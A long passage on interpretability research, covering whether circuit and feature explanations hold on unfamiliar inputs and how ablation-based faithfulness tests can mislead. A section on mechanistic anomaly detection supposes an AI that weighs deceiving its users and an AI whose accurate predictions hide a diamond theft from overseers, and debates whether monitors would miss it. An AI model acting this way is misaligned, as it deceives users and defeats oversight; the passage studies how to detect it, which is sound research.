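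The objection is right about the model alone, but a bank usually applies more than the model. If it fills in a blank income as €3,000 and then refuses the applicant, its decision depends on both the imputation and the model. An explanation should cover both and tell her that the bank assumed €3,000. The Court of Justice's requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied" supports this. If the model accepts "missing" as a value, the blank itself may be part of the reason for a refusal, and the bank should tell her that too.

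If the bank has neither filled the gap nor made a decision, it can still work out whether the missing value could change the decision. When every possible completion leads to a refusal, the bank can explain that refusal without asking for the value. When different completions lead to different decisions, it can tell our applicant that the model would approve her at €4,400 a month and refuse her below that, and let her decide whether to reveal her income.

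## Do explanations of a network's internals hold on unfamiliar inputs?

A rule drawn from a bank's files summarises decisions that the model has already made. An account of how a network computes its outputs might also hold on inputs nobody has tried, since the network could run the same computation on them. This matters a great deal to safety researchers, because nobody can test a language model on every text people might give it. Developers can fix the failures they see in testing, so the most dangerous ones are likely to occur in situations nobody tested. Someone who knew how the model worked might foresee such a failure.

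In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a science of AI should predict cases it has not yet seen. Their example is Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid whose nectar lay at the end of a spur nearly 30 cm long. He predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it, and naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Most work on network internals is still descriptive by this standard. Researchers usually find a circuit in one trained model, such as the language model GPT-2 Small. They typically don't know whether a larger version has the same circuit, or whether the circuit would appear again if training started from different random values.

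### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before they try to explain it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) is an early, clear account of how this can go wrong. Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings of brackets. The strings used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the model had to close each one with the right kind.

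A transformer does this with attention. At each position, an attention head compares a list of numbers called a query with a "key" from every earlier position, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys match best. In the trained models, the first layer computed how deeply nested each bracket was, and the second layer used that depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

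Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer by keeping only the directions in which its keys and queries varied most over 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. With eight directions, the simplified model failed on some brackets that the original got right at depths 11 and 12, just deeper than any in training. The simplified signals seem to carry coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, which is enough for easy strings but not harder ones.

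Another simplification made the second layer attend only to the best-matching position instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model agreed closely with the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original, which got about 75% of the brackets right. This error is more worrying for safety than the four-direction version's, because it would lead a developer to miss some real failures rather than expect ones that don't happen.

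They then trained larger models on Java functions to predict the next character of code. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed the predictions more often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gap came from a head that appears to copy words from earlier in the text. With this head simplified, the model kept its original prediction for repeated words 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. More deeply nested Java produced no noticeable gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

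Part of the problem is that Friedman and colleagues chose the directions using familiar strings, so a wider sample might help. But a method that keeps the largest variations will also discard a feature that accounts for very little of the variation in the signal, even if that feature is essential in unusual cases. Friedman and colleagues point to a similar mistake in neuroscience, where researchers who showed bars and grids to the retina could not discover that some of its cells respond only to an object moving differently from its background.

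### A circuit that does better than the model

One of the best-studied circuits in GPT-2 Small lets it complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers who found the circuit described it as a simple algorithm that lists the names, removes any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted "Mary was happy" before the last clause. Both names then appear twice, so the algorithm removes both and has no name left to output. In a third version, Mary appears three times. The table gives the average gap in log-odds between the right name and the wrong one. A gap of 2.1 means the right name gets about 89% of the probability when only the two names are considered.

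| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Mary" once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The last column measures faithfulness, and its ideal value is 1. The circuit kept working on inputs where its supposed algorithm should fail, and it did much better than the model it was meant to explain.

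This happens because the ablation test replaced the signals on every path outside the circuit with averages. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the heads that detect repeated names. When both names are repeated, the test therefore erases the evidence that "Mary" is repeated, so the circuit detects only the repeated "John", suppresses it and gives the right answer. In the full model, some of these heads attend about equally to both repeated names, which makes the model less confident.

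The published explanation had the right parts but an incomplete algorithm. Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 components, with 10 extra connections for a second "Mary" and 20 for a third. These extended circuits recovered just under 80% of the model's log-odds gap. The original algorithm also leaves out name order, but the model did better when the right name came first in the prompt, apparently because one early head favours whichever name appears first.

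Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for its components, although some of the overlap was guaranteed because they built the extended circuits by adding connections to the old one. A search of the rest of the model did find no important new heads. We should not expect the same for every task. In the tests described at the start, most pairs of variants of a task had circuits that did not work on each other's prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also reports that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

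Rai and colleagues respond to this variety by narrowing each circuit's domain. Their method first sorts prompts into groups that the model seems to process similarly, then finds a separate circuit for each group. It needs no labels for the variants of the task. But a new prompt may belong to none of the groups, in which case no circuit applies to it.

### Predicting which answers will be wrong

Even an incomplete explanation of a model could be useful if it helped people spot wrong answers. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. They began with tasks for which earlier research had at least partly identified the mechanism. In one, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two limits. The correct algorithm compares the price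 with each limit, then checks that the price passed both tests.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Using familiar prompts, find the part of the network's signal that carries an intermediate result, such as the outcome of one comparison.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and copy that part of the signal into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
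3. Check whether the answers to the familiar prompts change as the algorithm predicts. If they usually do, rate the new answer as likely to be right.

The simplest alternative is the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gives its answer. Another is a probe, a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones from the network's signal at the end of the prompt. Huang and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table covers five of their ten tests on unfamiliar inputs.

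| Task and change | Model's accuracy, familiar → new | Confidence (best version) | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price limits, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
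| Instruction following, rephrased | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten tests, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Performance on familiar inputs is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. For example, the probe scored 0.955 on the original price task, better than counterfactual simulation, but fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed.

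Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal how it will behave. Their results support the whole method better than they support this general claim. A probe trained on the causally important part of the signal scored only 0.693 after the currency change. On rephrased indirect-object prompts, it scored 0.665, while a probe on parts that supposedly played no causal role scored 0.749. The 0.856 score on the price task also depended on a rule for extracting the model's answer from its text, and a simpler version that looked at the first few words scored 0.624.

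The method also requires knowing the right algorithm in advance. It did slightly worse than the model's confidence on ordinary multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra and involve mechanisms researchers know little about. The changes to the inputs were also fairly mild, such as typing errors, translation and rephrasing, and the task itself always stayed the same. A developer could use counterfactual simulation to check a familiar task in a new setting, but not to predict what the model might do on a new kind of task.

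### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Two models can agree on all familiar inputs and still follow different rules, as the two classifiers that fitted the same six-row table did. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. A model could succeed by checking either that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested, because every training string satisfied both rules or neither.

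All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested. The counting rule accepts all of these strings, while the nesting rule rejects them all. Of the models, 66 accepted every string, 28 rejected at least 90%, and many were in between.

On unfamiliar strings, another 18 models accepted anything that began with an opening bracket. They can't have been using this rule on familiar data, because they would have accepted half of the invalid strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. An explanation based on the models' behaviour on familiar strings would have missed the rule.

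Attention heads, examined on familiar strings alone, partly predicted which rule a model would follow on new ones. In some models, a head distinguished the positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones, which proves that the brackets are not properly nested. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. However, about a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head.

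The head was less useful if one already knew how the models had been built. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, predictions based on the head scored 0.85 at picking out the nesting models from a random held-out group, while predictions based on the number of layers and two other settings scored 0.95. But for models with a combination of settings that the predictor had never seen, the head still scored 0.73, while the settings scored 0.54, which is close to guessing.

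A second experiment used 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. On familiar sentences, they could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Fifty-nine models had an attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary. The published scores imply that about 45 of these used the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about eight of the 20 models without the head. The head therefore helps predict which rule a model will use on new sentences, but predictions based on it would often be wrong.

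### What the two papers disagree about

Li and colleagues ablated the bracket models by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. If the special heads carried out the nesting rule, the models should then have followed it less closely. Models with one type of special head did, but models with the other, much more common type followed the rule more closely. Those heads had therefore been making the models follow the rule less closely, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. In the question-forming models, removing the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

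The ablation's effect also depended on the data. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed the results on new ones a great deal. Across models, the two effects correlated at just 0.24, though this figure probably exaggerates the difference, because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed and left little variation to correlate. Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but are less reliable elsewhere. If so, finding that an ablation has little effect on familiar data is weak evidence that the ablated mechanism doesn't matter.

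Huang and colleagues rely on causal features, whereas Li and colleagues think a feature can be worth watching even if the model doesn't use it. They compare such a feature to red hair, an inherited trait that goes along with a different tolerance for painkillers. The two papers predict different things, so they contradict each other less than this suggests. Huang and colleagues predict whether one model's individual answers are right, using a mechanism they already know to be correct for the task. Li and colleagues predict which of several rules a model has learned, using a pattern they observed across many similar models.

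That limits how far each result applies to a large commercial model. The developer usually has only one such model and can't train 270 copies to find out which internal patterns go with which behaviour. The causal method works on a single model, but only for tasks with a known solution, and ablating parts of the model on familiar prompts might reveal little about how it behaves on new ones.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

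Circuits and attention heads are hard to find in large models, so many researchers use sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal signal as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the signal, and researchers label it by looking at the inputs that activate it. Both the dictionary and the labels depend on the data used to produce them.

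Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, distinguish two standards for saying that a feature represents a concept. One requires the feature to pick out the right inputs within a dataset, and the other requires it to do so over the whole space of possible signals, including regions with no data. They searched 36 sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B for features that represent the first letter of a word. Only 5% of the features they matched to letters came close to representing exactly that. A feature matched to "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so its meaning was closer to "b near the start". A rule describing this feature scored 0.93 on held-out examples but only 0.55 over the model's whole vocabulary, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

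New combinations of familiar concepts cause a different problem. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used artificial signals whose true concepts were known. For example, the training data might pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third, while the test data paired the first with the third. Sparse autoencoders did badly on the new combinations.

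This happens even though the information is there. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, takes a signal of about 920 dimensions with the best methods, or about 20,000 with a purely linear method such as an ordinary probe. A typical large model has about 4,096, which is enough for the best methods but too few for a linear one. In their tests, a standard algorithm recovered new combinations almost perfectly when it had the true dictionary. It failed with the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, because many of the learned directions were badly wrong. Nobody has the true dictionary for a real model, so researchers would first need better ways to learn one.

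A dictionary can also go out of date when the kind of text changes. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, compare the directions a dictionary mainly covers with those in which the model's signal is strongest on new text. Let Δ be the distance between these two sets of directions. They prove that

*(γ ÷ 2) × Δ² ≤ extra error ≤ (r ÷ 2) × Δ².*

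The extra error is how much worse the dictionary's directions reproduce the new signal than the best set of the same size. γ is the drop in signal strength from the weakest direction in the best set to the strongest one outside it, and r is the difference in signal strength between the strongest and weakest of all directions. If γ is above zero, any mismatch between the dictionary's directions and the best set adds error.

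Their remedy rotates the dictionary towards the new directions, then adjusts it to fit a sample of about 2,000 new signals. This takes under three seconds on the two smaller models in the table. The scores measure how much the model's output changes after removing the 32 features the dictionary ranks most important. A larger change suggests that those features really mattered.

| Model and new text | Original dictionary | Retrained on new text | Realigned |
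| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small, later web pages | 1.017 | 1.118 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2 Small, financial filings | 1.025 | 1.034 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2 Small, prompts that induce false answers | 0.737 | 0.528 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-1.4B, later web pages | 1.091 | 1.315 | 1.354 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.828 | 0.821 | 1.652 |
| Pythia-1.4B, prompts that induce false answers | 1.021 | 1.393 | 1.693 |
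| Llama-3.1-8B, prompts that induce false answers | 0.789 | – | 0.794 |

(The first six rows use transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input.)

The gains are large for the two smaller models but tiny for Llama, the largest. The distance Δ also can't fully explain the gains. When Lim and colleagues used only the rotation on GPT-2 with the prompts that induce false answers, Δ fell from 7.63 to zero, yet the score dropped from 0.74 to 0.44. Adding the second step raised the score to 0.96, even though Δ rose to 1.59. The theorem concerns how well the dictionary reproduces the signal, and a dictionary can reproduce the signal well while its features explain the output badly.

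Realignment also means that a feature's old label may no longer fit. The features activate on the same inputs as before, but each now stands for a different direction and so has a different effect. For a prompt whose next word should be "American", the top three features originally pointed away from nationalities, and after realignment they pointed towards them. The method also needs a sample of the new text, so a developer can use it to repair an explanation after the inputs have changed, but not to predict whether the explanation will hold.

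### When a claim carries over

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of these failures come from claiming more than the evidence supports. They borrow a "ladder" of three kinds of evidence from the study of causation and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A signal in one layer goes along with refusals | One can predict refusals from that layer | Whether the model uses the signal to refuse |
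| Changing the signal changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works against new tricks |
| On one prompt that got past the safeguards, a particular change would have made the model refuse | A claim about that prompt alone | Other prompts, without further knowledge of the model's structure |

Most work on circuits provides the second kind of evidence, but researchers often describe the result as the mechanism for a behaviour. To apply the result to new inputs, they also have to assume that certain causal relations stay the same. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state that assumption and identify which alternatives the evidence rules out. For instance, if friendly texts in the data are always about films, no amount of such data can show whether a feature represents friendliness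 or films.

This helps to explain the results from Huang and colleagues and from Li and colleagues, whose evidence applies to new cases only where their assumptions hold. Huang and colleagues assume that a correct answer to a changed prompt comes from the same algorithm as before, which is reasonable for a price comparison in another currency. Li and colleagues assume that a new model resembles the ones they studied, and their predictions got worse when the new model's training settings were unfamiliar.

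An explanation can state its assumption that the usual causal relations will hold on unfamiliar inputs, but the assumption may still be false. A new way around a model's safeguards may work because those relations fail, and a developer who has never seen the method can't check whether they will hold.

### Using the limits of an explanation as a warning

Even if nobody can guarantee that an explanation will hold on new inputs, we may be able to notice when it fails. A simple approach is to look for unfamiliar features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that small shifts in the wording of prompts can lower a language model's benchmark scores, and that sparse autoencoders can detect the shift in individual prompts.

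Mechanistic anomaly detection starts with an explanation of why the model behaves as it does on trusted inputs. It then checks whether the same explanation accounts for the model's output on each new input. If the explanation doesn't, the system raises a warning, even if the output looks normal.

A thought experiment shows why it is useful to check whether an explanation holds on a new input. A powerful AI predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. In all the training examples, the cameras show a diamond because one is there. Then a thief replaces it with a photograph, and the AI correctly predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond. A person who sees only the prediction would think the diamond was still there. But if the AI made the prediction by working out that there was a photograph, the explanation of its training predictions wouldn't account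 for this one, and a system that checks for such a mismatch would raise a warning.

A sufficiently broad explanation of a model's behavior in training might also cover behavior that the method should flag. Suppose a model considers on every input whether to deceive its users, and in training always decides against it. A full description of the model includes this step, so it would also cover an input on which the model decides to deceive. Supporters of the method therefore want to check every smaller explanation that is good enough for the training data. One of these replaces the decision with a fixed "no". It works on all the training examples but fails the first time the model deceives, so the system would raise a warning.

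Such a strict test would give many false alarms. When both names in the indirect-object prompts appear twice, GPT-2 Small uses connections that the original explanation of the model left out. A detector based on that explanation should flag these prompts, even though the model still strongly favours the right name. A warning shows that the model reached its answer in an unfamiliar way, but someone would still have to check whether the answer was wrong.

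Critics worry more about missed alarms. An explanation based on a network's components describes how it computes a prediction, but doesn't guarantee that those components represent what people think they do. The AI might have no exact concept of a diamond staying where it is, only a similar one that also covers a convincing replacement. If a thief left such a replacement, the same mechanism would produce the same prediction, and the detector would find nothing unusual.

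Supporters reply that nobody has described such a case in enough detail to show it could happen. If the AI correctly predicts what the cameras show after a theft, they expect some part of its computation to reflect what changed, so a smaller explanation without that part should fail. If its prediction is wrong, the developer can train it on the new example. They concede that the argument can't be settled until somebody defines precisely what counts as an explanation.

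The "b" feature in Gemma-2-2B is a small, harmless example of what the critics fear. It responds to "listBox" just as it does to words that begin with "b". A detector that checks only for a change of mechanism might not flag this, while a person relying on the label "starts with b" would be misled. The researchers could find the mistake by checking the whole vocabulary, but a similar check wouldn't work for diamond theft, because nobody can list every way of stealing a diamond.

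## Can an explanation be tested by removing parts of the input or the network?

Researchers can't check an explanation against a known correct answer, because they don't know in advance which words or components the model relied on. Instead, they usually remove the parts that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. But the model then has to process an input, or an internal signal, unlike any in its training.

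### Deleting the important words, or keeping only those

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, introduced two tests of this kind, and they are still standard. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, uses both to study what happens to explanations when developers strip attention layers out of a model. Let x be a text, E the words that an explanation marks as important, and p the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for x:

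*comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without E)*

*sufficiency = p(x) − p(E alone).*

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words it marks as important should greatly lower the probability the model gives its prediction, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should lower it little. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a short film review that a model rates as positive with a probability of 0.7. Without the marked words, the probability falls to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. Researchers usually repeat the test with the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, or similar shares, and average the results.

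The sufficiency test is much weaker than the guarantee that a sufficient reason gives, because it tries only one replacement for the other words, usually a blank.

### What a drop in confidence can mean

A text full of gaps is unlike the texts a model learned from. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a simple case. Suppose someone trains BERT, an early language model, to label single words as positive or negative, then tests each word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol. Because the word is the whole input, every test compares the model's output for a word with its output for the mask alone. The mask never appears in the sentiment data, so the model's output for it depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random numbers used to start training.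 If the model happens to rate the mask as 90% positive, "excellent" will look unimportant and "dreadful" will look very important.

Hsia and colleagues deliberately exploited the same weakness. They trained a detector to tell whole reviews from cut-down ones and wrapped it around an existing model. The wrapper passed whole reviews to the original model, but when the detector identified a review with its important words missing, the wrapper set the probability of the original class to zero. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of one method's explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the model's accuracy on whole reviews. With the wrapper, even explanations made of randomly chosen words scored 0.65, whereas the best real method scored 0.38 without it.

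The result shows that two models can treat whole reviews alike, with the same explanations, and still get very different scores. It doesn't show that published scores are inflated, because nobody builds an ordinary model this way. But a lender could use this method to make its explanations look more faithful than they are.

### Retraining after removal

An early response was to train a new model on the cut-down inputs, so that they would no longer be strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this "remove and retrain", or ROAR. (This is a different Hooker from the one who studied shuffling.) ROAR tests an attribution method for images as follows:

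1. Use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels, say 30%, with an average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times and take the average.

A method scores higher the further accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues showed why step 3 matters by replacing a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in each image. A network that classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly got only 0.5% of these images right. After retraining, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images. In this test, many popular attribution methods did no better than a random choice of pixels.

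They also tried artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that deliberately put the 12 useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features had been removed.

Hooker and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations, which is also a problem for retraining after shuffling. Suppose the bank records income in two identical columns and its model uses only the first. An explanation that points to the first column is correct. But if the bank deletes that column and retrains, the new model will use the second and be just as accurate, so the test will score the correct explanation poorly.

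In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023, updated 2026) blurred the importance maps produced by various methods. Blurring can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A different kind of smoothing improved it in 74. ROAD, a later variant of ROAR designed to reduce such biases, had the same fault.

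Blurring a map probably improves its score because the pixels removed then form solid patches. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so much of it remains when scattered pixels are removed. On photographs of birds, a retrained network was still right 71% of the time when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% of the time when the half removed formed a single random rectangle. Neither choice of pixels depended on the network. Some of the improvements from blurring were small, and the count of 76 ignores their size, but a benchmark on which blurring so regularly raises scores is a poor way to choose between methods.

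### Training the model on gaps

Hase and colleagues dispute part of the case for retraining. They argue that when a single trained model's confidence drops, the change to the input must be the cause, because nothing else changed. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's response to a strange input may reflect its random starting point.

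Their remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words from the start. Each text appears twice in its training batch, once whole and once with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random, with the same label both times. Unlike ROAR, this lets a developer test the same model that will make the decisions. Over six datasets, it lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

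Explanations of the models trained on gaps often scored worse. Comprehensiveness fell by as much as 24 points for explanations found by random search. The ranking of explanation methods could also change. On a dataset where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, anchors had a better sufficiency score than LIME for the ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better), but a worse one for the models trained on gaps (31.0 against 27.1).

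Hase and colleagues conclude that the tests are easier to pass when the inputs are strange, since it takes less searching to find a deletion that sends the model's confidence to an extreme. That probably explains part of the lower scores. But a model trained on text with missing words has also learned to guess from whatever words remain, so it may really depend less on any particular ones. We can't separate these two effects using the lower scores alone.

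They also compared five ways of removing a word, including cutting it out, masking it and setting the numbers that represent it to zero. For ordinary models, the choice could change accuracy by more than ten points. One of the worst methods filled the gap with likely words from another language model, perhaps because a realistic replacement is not necessarily neutral and can add evidence of its own. Training models on inputs with missing words almost removed the differences between the four methods they tried it with.

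*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changing the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. Most models already in use don't meet the second condition, so their developers would need to retrain them.

### A random yardstick

If strange inputs distort these tests, the distortion might be worse on texts from a new source. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, fine-tuned BERT on one set of reviews and tested its explanations on others. They expected faithfulness to fall on the unfamiliar reviews, but in many cases the measured scores rose. The table gives comprehensiveness for a model trained on Yelp reviews of businesses, with words chosen by two attribution methods and at random.

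| Reviews used in the test | Random words | DeepLift | Scaled attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp (familiar) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Full film reviews | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

DeepLift's higher scores on film reviews don't show that it explains the model better there than on the business reviews the model was trained on. Scores for random words rose by just as much, leaving DeepLift's lead over them at 0.04 in all three rows, because the model's predictions had become easier to change. Scaled attention, however, nearly doubled its lead over random words on full film reviews. In another test, where the model moved from reviews of musical instruments to reviews of groceries, random words scored 0.27, higher than both DeepLift (0.25) and plain attention (0.22).

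Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar text only if it beats a random choice of words, and trusting it more the larger its lead. This comparison takes little compute and needs no retraining. It corrects for the damage done by deleting any set of that many words, but not for damage particular to the words a method picks. For instance, removing every adjective may leave a stranger text than removing the same number of words at random.

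### Stating what was changed

Graph neural networks, which classify things such as molecules from their parts and the links between them, have their own versions of both tests. Some set the features of the unimportant parts to zero, some delete all the unimportant links, and some delete a random selection. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, put them all into one form. For an explanation R, which is a part of the graph:

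*sufficiency score = the average change in output, over altered graphs drawn from P that keep R intact.*

P is the validity domain of the test. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, depending on the model and the graph, replacing P with another distribution can change the score by its entire possible range. They conclude that nobody can interpret a faithfulness score without knowing P and the measure of change. If a bank certified its own explanations and did not have to disclose P, it could choose one that gave them good scores.

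Their experiment compared the explanations of three graph networks. On familiar graphs, one network scored 81 and another 78 when P allowed parts of other graphs to be swapped in, but they scored 82 and 84 when P only removed links. The third came last both times. On unfamiliar graphs with swapping, the third came first, but its two-point lead was well within the variation between runs. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar advice for text, where masking a word can give different results from replacing it.

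Some tests also don't penalize explanations for including irrelevant parts of the input. If a test deletes everything in the explanation, an explanation that lists the whole input will score very well, since nothing is left. Azzolin and colleagues suggest deleting a fixed number of links from the explanation instead, so that including useless links reduces the effect of the deletion. When they padded one network's explanations from the top 30% of links to the top 90%, the score on their test fell from 54 to 34. On an existing test that deletes a random share of the explanation, the score rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

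### Three ways to switch off part of a network

Researchers test circuits in much the same way, by ablating everything outside the circuit. But they have to replace an ablated component's output with some value, because later components will compute something from whatever they receive.

Suppose a component's signal is 6 for half of the prompts in a test and 4 for the other half.

| Ablation | Replacement signal | In the example | What later components receive |
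| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Zeros | 0 | A value that never occurs |
| Mean | The average over a set of prompts | 5 | A value near the usual ones, though it may never occur |
| Resampling | The signal from another prompt, called the donor | 4 or 6 | A normal value that may not fit the rest of this prompt |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that resampling has several other names, including activation patching. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes another option, optimal ablation, in which a program learns the best constant to replace each signal.

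The three types also remove different information. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out that mean ablation and resampling delete only what varies between prompts. In the example, later components still receive a signal of about 5. Zero ablation removes that signal too.

The right circuit can therefore depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network built to report what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every prompt. Resampling replaces this signal with an identical one, so a circuit can leave the connection out. Zero ablation destroys the signal, so the circuit has to include it. Earlier researchers had found three circuit-finding programs imperfect on this network, but they had compared the results of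 programs that used resampling, or an approximation to it, with a "correct" circuit based on zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues based the correct circuit on resampling and applied all three programs to connections, each program recovered it perfectly.

Miller and colleagues also retested the GPT-2 Small circuit for choosing between "John" and "Mary". Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's log-odds gap between the two names. Other reasonable ablation methods, such as ablating connections instead of whole components, gave scores above 100% or below zero. Miller and colleagues think researchers should choose the ablation to suit their question. Replacing activations with zeros is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever tells the model that the next word is a name, and replacing them with averages is appropriate if it should cover only the choice of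 name.

The choice of ablation method also affects the earlier question of whether circuits carry over to new prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, in every model it tested with resampling, circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they came from than on other bands. The advantage was not statistically significant in any model under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation.

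### Signals the network never produces

Combining parts of real signals can produce a signal that the network never normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's normal signals are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first number from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. Similarly, splicing records is safe only when each feature's allowed values don't depend on the others.

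Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures, which have no effect on later layers, from "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways that the network does not normally use. An experiment that causes a pernicious departure can produce the result a researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the network usually works.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily this happens by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an altered signal pushed the model outside its usual range. Liu and Chen then switched them off to see which experiments had depended on them. One technique searches for the direction in a signal that changes the model's answer when swapped between prompts. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", when individual units were pushed out of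 their normal range, 81% to 100% of the technique's successes drew most of their effect from the planted pathways.

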